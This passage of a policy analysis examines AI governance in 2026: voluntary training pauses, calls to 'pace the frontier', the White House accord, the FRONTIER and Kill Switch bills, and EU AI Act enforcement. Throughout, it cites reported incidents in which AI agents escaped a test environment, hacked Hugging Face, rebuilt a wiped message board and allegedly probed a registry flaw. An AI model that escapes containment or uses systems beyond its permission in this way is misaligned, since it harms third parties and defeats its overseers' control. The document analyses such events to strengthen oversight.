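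It is also unclear who inside OpenAI is responsible for such decisions. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk now report to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation, and OpenAI could change the arrangement without outside approval.

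No rival had to match any of these pauses. OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, before Anthropic put off pretraining in November. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and Anthropic's planned delay is about 42 days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On his figures, Anthropic would give up about a ninth to a quarter of such a lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

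Voluntary pauses therefore did better than critics of self-regulation might have expected. Anthropic's delay is particularly hard to dismiss because the company had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so it was not bound to delay. But there is no assurance that the next pause will come in time or last long enough. A law could provide some of that assurance, although the pending FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend internal use only where the risk was catastrophic and imminent, a test that the Hugging Face attack might not have met.

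### Why a company might be unable to slow down alone

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories. The first day's list had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (copied in akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

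The statement asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. It concerns AI that does AI research, most of which takes place out of public view. The signatories acknowledge that no single laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. A later section covers formal models of such races.

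Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped word the statement. The company also endorsed it, but expected pacing to be needed "at some point in the future", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its first training pause. Altman then argued that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

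On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

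He explicitly rejected a halt to training. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now, because researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying today's models. Anthropic's six-week delay is between a ninth and a seventeenth as long.

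Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
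3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The second step needs the government partly because competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Companies that tried to solve the prisoner's dilemma by private contract could be taken to court. But Amodei argued that companies should work on voluntary standards without waiting for Congress, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

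By November Anthropic's CEO was asking for legislation, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. It would accept a longer wait if the rule applied to everyone, but a company that waited 90 days with every generation of models while its rivals did not would fall behind quickly.

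Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory that pauses while the rest continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They add that investors also press companies not to pause. They cite an estimate from The Information that Anthropic alone entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The company has committed much of that money for years.

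A company can evidently stop for some weeks without losing its position, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but nobody has tested a pause of a year. The claim that the world would be no safer if one company paused is too strong for dangers inside that company, because a laboratory that stops running a badly contained agent removes that agent's threat whatever its rivals do. The claim is more convincing for dangers that come from the general level of AI capability, which a rival would reach anyway.

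Their remedy starts with three questions for every developer. Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer to each must include a responsible person, a date, and a number that others can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or admit that no one has done either.

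OpenAI's September pause only partly meets this standard. The company did stop, and the pause had dates and a length. But OpenAI's announcement, as the press reported it, named no individual who would answer for the decision to resume, and no outsider could block that decision. The embedded evaluators would not change this, because they can only observe and report. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving them contractual authority to stop certain actions, such as starting a training run above a given size.

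They also want each developer to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two times could warn of a problem but would not measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. Publishing this information would cost little and reveal no technical secrets, so a company could do it alone. But they acknowledge that publishing it would not by itself slow anyone down, and they leave binding stops to contracts and eventually to law.

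### Replies to the call for a slower pace

President Trump dismissed the idea within two days. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he asked on Truth Social when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In China, the state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan gave some grounds for this view, since it keeps advanced chips from China while asking for its cooperation.

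Others suspected a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a stock-market listing when Amodei published his first essay, and a warning about how powerful a product is can also advertise it. The blogger Alberto mentions this reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but treats Amodei's concern as sincere. He also observes that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier. A slowdown that preserved the current order would benefit both.

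Trump's objection conflicts with this one, because self-interested companies would have little reason to seek rules that bankrupted them. The more plausible version of this objection is that the leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The timing of Anthropic's delay is some evidence that it was not a sales pitch. The company announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, when the news could disappoint new shareholders and was too late to promote the listing. Companies can also be self-interested and still be right, so the evidence about the incidents matters more than the motives of those who cite it.

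Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, were more cautious about the employees' statement. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they warn that AI should not be slowed lightly, because AI could bring new medicines and plentiful robotic labour. They recommend that the government prepare now for possible pacing, through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Their recommendation is close to what the employees had asked for and does not depend on accepting Amodei's forecast.

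Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would delay their release but not their development, and it would not have prevented an internal research model from attacking Hugging Face.

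Some critics consider the companies' proposals much too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, supports most of Amodei's principles but argues that the promise to give evaluators access like an employee's "has not entirely survived contact with reality". According to the post, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but held back part of the promised access to protect their intellectual property and because full access is expensive and inconvenient. If this is right, the companies narrowed their main promise on verification within three months of making it.

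## The 2026 White House accord and the bills that would make oversight mandatory

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in the House, both rely on external audits. Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly begun to narrow their promises of such outside verification by November. A company that skipped an audit would be breaking a promise under the accord, but under the bill it would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day.

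### The accord of 29 September

Six executives signed the accord with President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

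1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

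The first layer addresses the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. But the accord names no regulator, deadline or penalty. Each company chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In December the signatories set themselves a year-end deadline for hiring auditors, but they face no fine if they miss it. Audits take time, so the first findings will probably not come before 2027. The accord deserves little credit for the outside evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI, because about two weeks before the signing both companies had promised to admit them.

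The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), this may put them at risk under competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first version of their plan on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build models.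 Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Most of the criticism concerned preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers in 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

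Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July as a separate bill. It would block state requirements for developers on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, all tied mainly to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States would keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI. The bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's, but it is permanent because it lacks the draft's three-year limit. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft, now backs the bill, according to Trahan's office.

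### Coverage and duties under the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides companies into three tiers. Companies in each tier have all the duties of the tier below, and the financial tests cover the previous three years.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
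- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that they do. They must also send Commerce regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce, to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months.

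The spending test covers companies that spend billions on training before they sell much, which SB 53 mostly misses. A weakness is that officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill should ordinarily delay releases very little. As under SB 53, a company could publish its transparency report on the day of release, and would not have to wait for the auditor or for Commerce. Large developers would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but this is not a licence, because the bill lists no grounds for officials to refuse a complete registration.

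The lack of a required approval also limits what the audits can do for safety. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to a critical assessment, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The government would receive both the assessment and the verifier's opinion. But the bill contains no express fine for rejecting a recommendation, so a company could disagree with its verifier and carry on unless officials found grounds for an emergency order.

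### What makes an audit informative

An audit is informative if the auditor could have found a serious problem and was free to report it. Finding a problem depends on access, which a company can limit, as OpenAI did by giving METR and Redwood Research a one-week scope. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and they would have to disclose any important limit on what they saw. The annual auditors would have a similar right of access, but the company could forbid them to take notes or copy documents.

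Whether an auditor can report freely depends largely on who chooses and pays it, and under the bill the developer does both. The developer could not tie an annual auditor's fee to the result, but it could hire a different auditor the following year. In a small market, the risk of being replaced would put strong pressure on verifiers. If six companies needed verifiers and only three firms did the work, each firm would have two clients on average, and losing one might cost it half its income. Commerce could remove most of this pressure by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on developers, but the bill does not provide for this.

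The bill does give verifiers some reason to be careful. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it showed that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. A verifier with doubts would therefore protect itself by writing them down. Lawsuits would be a weaker threat, because the bill shields verifiers from suits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

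Independence can also conflict with competence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects the new firms to attract former engineers from major AI companies. These engineers know where to look for problems, but they may still own shares in a former employer or hope to work there again.

An auditor also needs a standard, and the yearly audit would use the company's own framework. That makes the audit fairly easy to carry out but gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The bill partly corrects this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The verifier would have a harder task, because under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

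Nobody can measure those probabilities well, and the test could be very permissive. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Supporters of strong regulation should want a stricter test, such as a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, although verifiers would find that just as hard to estimate.

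The accord settles even less, leaving access, pay and the standard to each company. One signatory could commission a thorough investigation and another a short review of its paperwork, and both could say they had complied.

### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could slow development much more than its audits. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one of several listed causes, including cyberattacks and escape from human control, will lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same thresholds. The bill defines an imminent risk broadly, as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster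 itself could be months away.

The procedure has two stages. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on the basis of new findings. Together, the first two orders could stop work for up to 135 days. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

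An order would normally also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. A suspension would therefore delay development, because the company could not use outputs it had already collected to build a successor in the meantime.

Compared with Commerce's export directive of June 2026, the bill would give a company reasons for a restriction, a hearing and an end date. It would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce justified the June directive by the danger of foreign military-intelligence use, and an official could give that reason again and argue that the new law did not apply.

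### The other bills

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. These include loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the bill's thresholds and fines. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are much higher, but it would let officials act on a risk before any harm occurs.

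The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The bill does not set a standard that the models must meet.

| Text | Trigger | Who checks | Power to stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A company trains or deploys frontier models | The company, its outside auditor and its board | None outside the company | None |
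| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties as revenue and spending rise | Outside auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and prison if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training compute worth over $100 million and $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | The developer reports incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million for defying an emergency order |
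| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | At least $1 million a day |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. It would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed, so the length of the delay would depend on how quickly Congress and the president set one up. A hostile president could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without a head. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Today's models already show at least the first two abilities to some degree, so the bill's reach would depend on how many criteria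 a model must meet and how fully.

Anthropic's legislative proposals are stricter than the FRONTIER Act but stop short of a ban. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases even when there is no emergency. He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one. This would directly slow the development of every generation, while the FRONTIER Act would slow development only when the secretary issued an order.

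### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the bills

The attack is a hard test because it began inside a company, during an evaluation, and mainly involved a model that was unavailable to customers. It also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release about two weeks earlier.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the research model. The bill applies to models that companies use as well as those they sell, and a leading model of 2026 has very probably passed the threshold of 10^26 training operations. OpenAI would also probably have had to report the attack, because the bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even during a test. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could dispute that the term applies, but it would be hard to argue that agents that broke into another company were under control.

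The bill's requirement to report an incident within 72 hours of discovery would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed the attack sooner than that. It might have mattered more in May. The 72 hours start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and a regulator could argue that the unauthorised traffic OpenAI's engineers saw that month met this standard. That possibility would give companies a reason to investigate warnings instead of waiting until they were certain.

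A verifier with continuing access might also have noticed the traffic in May. The bill's assessments cover internal use, so the model's secrecy would not have prevented this. But the verifier would have had to pick out signals that OpenAI's staff misread.

Commerce might have been able to halt the model. No one has reported damage close to $1 billion from the attack, but the bill's test concerns what the model might do next. An official could have argued that agents that escape a test, hack a company and rebuild their message board after a wipe pose a present risk of something worse. OpenAI could have replied that it had already contained them. The government would have had a reasonable case for a provisional order under the "present or impending" definition.

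The Kill Switch Act fits the attack much less well, although its sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the research model. The revenue test might exclude even GPT-5.6 Sol, since a new model would have no revenue from the previous year, unless officials treated successive models as one system. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

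The exclusion was probably an accident of timing. The official copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and if every success counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. The drafters could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and remove it once a model reaches someone else's systems.

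The AI Risk Evaluation Act would not have covered the research model before release. Anthropic's proposed waiting period would have kept the model from building its successor but would probably have allowed the evaluation in which it escaped. The accord covers such a model during training, but it would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. The liability bills would instead have given the victim of a hack by an AI agent a right to sue. Of the bills already drafted, the FRONTIER Act deals with this incident best, mainly because it covers internal use and loss of control during a test.

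### The argument over binding audits

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing. The main disagreement is over what companies should get in return. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, which combined audits with a broad freeze on state laws. Broadband Breakfast noted that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants a single national standard, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

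The industry's case for one standard is stronger for audits than for disclosure, because three audits with different rules would give three sets of outsiders access to a developer's most sensitive systems. Each additional person with access gives a thief another possible way to steal the model weights.

A better argument for keeping audits voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. If Congress fixed the method now, companies might pay for certificates that prove little, and the public might trust the models more than it should. The accord would let six companies try different approaches first. This is a serious objection to the FRONTIER Act's judgement of adequacy, but a much weaker one to the yearly check on whether a company followed its framework, because that check requires no theory of catastrophic risk. Outsiders will also learn very little from the voluntary audits if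 the auditors report only to company boards.

The administration prefers self-policing for now. The accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time", and in its March legislative framework the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials lead the group, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

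Rep. Lori Trahan answers those who distrust regulators by proposing private verifiers, which her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". State attorneys general could also receive the reports and sue, so enforcement would not depend entirely on an administration that dislikes the law. This matters because Trump's appointees would otherwise write the rules, license the verifiers and decide whether to bring cases.

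Safety advocates mostly want the audits but disagree about whether to accept preemption in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the market for verifiers would take years to build, while preemption would begin immediately. The bill's timetable supports this objection. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce granted a licence the day it finished the rules, the deadline for hiring a verifier would fall about eighteen months after enactment.

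The gap also affects simpler duties. A large developer would not need a federal safety framework or a yearly audit until a year after enactment, and Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. If preemption took effect immediately, California could not enforce its own versions of these rules in the meantime. Congress could fix this simply by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty applied.

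### The November rework and the new Congress

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would replace the ban on state requirements with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal law and override weaker ones. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and by the end of November Trahan had not released the full text.

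A federal floor would preserve Illinois' audits, but courts would have to decide which laws are "more protective". That is easy when two laws differ only in whether the deadline is 24 or 72 hours, but harder when a state defines incidents more broadly and also gives companies longer to report them. Industry would also lose most of what it hoped to gain from a federal law, since stricter state laws would remain.

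Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act in the remaining weeks. He will have more influence in the new House, where he will hold the Democrats' fourth-highest post. He is also drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set a federal floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety laws, will join the new House and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them.

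Democrats have several competing bills and no agreed way to choose among them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

Mandatory audits seem to be the strongest requirement that could realistically become federal law. The president already committed to the idea in the accord, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. But a bill that lets states set stricter rules may lose the support of Obernolte and the trade groups, and one that stops them will lose Lieu and many of the safety advocates. Democrats cannot enact either version alone, so the most plausible compromise is temporary or narrow preemption of state law in exchange for binding audits. A ban on superintelligence has almost no chance of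 becoming law while Trump is president.

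## The European Union's binding rules for the same companies

While Congress debates mandatory audits, American frontier developers already have binding safety duties in Europe. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Europe is therefore the closest thing to a test of binding rules on the same companies and models. The test is still at an early stage, because the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later.

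### The duties and the Code of Practice

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also:

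- evaluate it, including with red-team tests;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of such risks, including hacking, AI that escapes human control, disasters involving biological or nuclear material, manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the rules are not a licensing system. But the duty to mitigate risk goes beyond SB 53, which mainly requires a company to follow its own framework.

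The Act's wording is general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach". No Chinese company had signed when TechInformed reviewed the list. Meta did not sign any chapter, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

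Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. It must prove its compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. The Code differs from the 2023 White House commitments because a company that abandons it still has legal duties under the Act.

### Powers and enforcement since August 2026

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three powers of the Commission's AI Office over these models as an escalating sequence. The office can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to add safeguards or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding and, in return, take no further action.

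The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but the Future of Life Institute lists both among the grounds for the full 3 per cent.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, although the law had already required these summaries for a year.

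OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November, the office asked both companies how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

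In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. Bloomberg added that a formal investigation could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission has accepted that risk when enforcing other laws. In July it imposed €890 million in penalties on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

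### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, when it is least certain that the Act applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Yet Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use.

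The Commission's statements differ on when the rules apply. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run until the model is retired. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market.

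Under the first interpretation, OpenAI had to assess whether its test environment would hold before it ran the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Under the second, the law would apply only after the environment had failed, so regulators could punish an escape but would have no clear basis for inspecting the environment beforehand. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, think the law has a gap here. One possible way round it, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

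OpenAI could claim the exemption more easily for its research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and had begun to reach customers. If any of those customers were in Europe, OpenAI could hardly argue that Sol was not yet on the market. No court has yet decided how far the exemption extends.

### What regulators learn that they did not know before

The clearest change is that a regulator now receives incident reports. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although it might have argued that SB 53 did not require a report in California. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack but may not require reports of future incidents. The report may have given the AI Office little extra information, because OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly.

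Other incidents show that such reporting can be incomplete. In May OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent researchers later alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no formal report on this incident or on another in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

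Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that the European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A reporting duty cannot fix that lack of knowledge, but the duty to assess risks might if the AI Office used it to demand better monitoring.

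The Act also requires documentation that companies probably would not have produced otherwise, mainly summaries of training data. Its effect on safety frameworks is harder to isolate because most large developers had published theirs before the duties began. Signatories of the safety chapter have to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. But xAI signed that chapter and still failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading, so signing is weak evidence of good practice.

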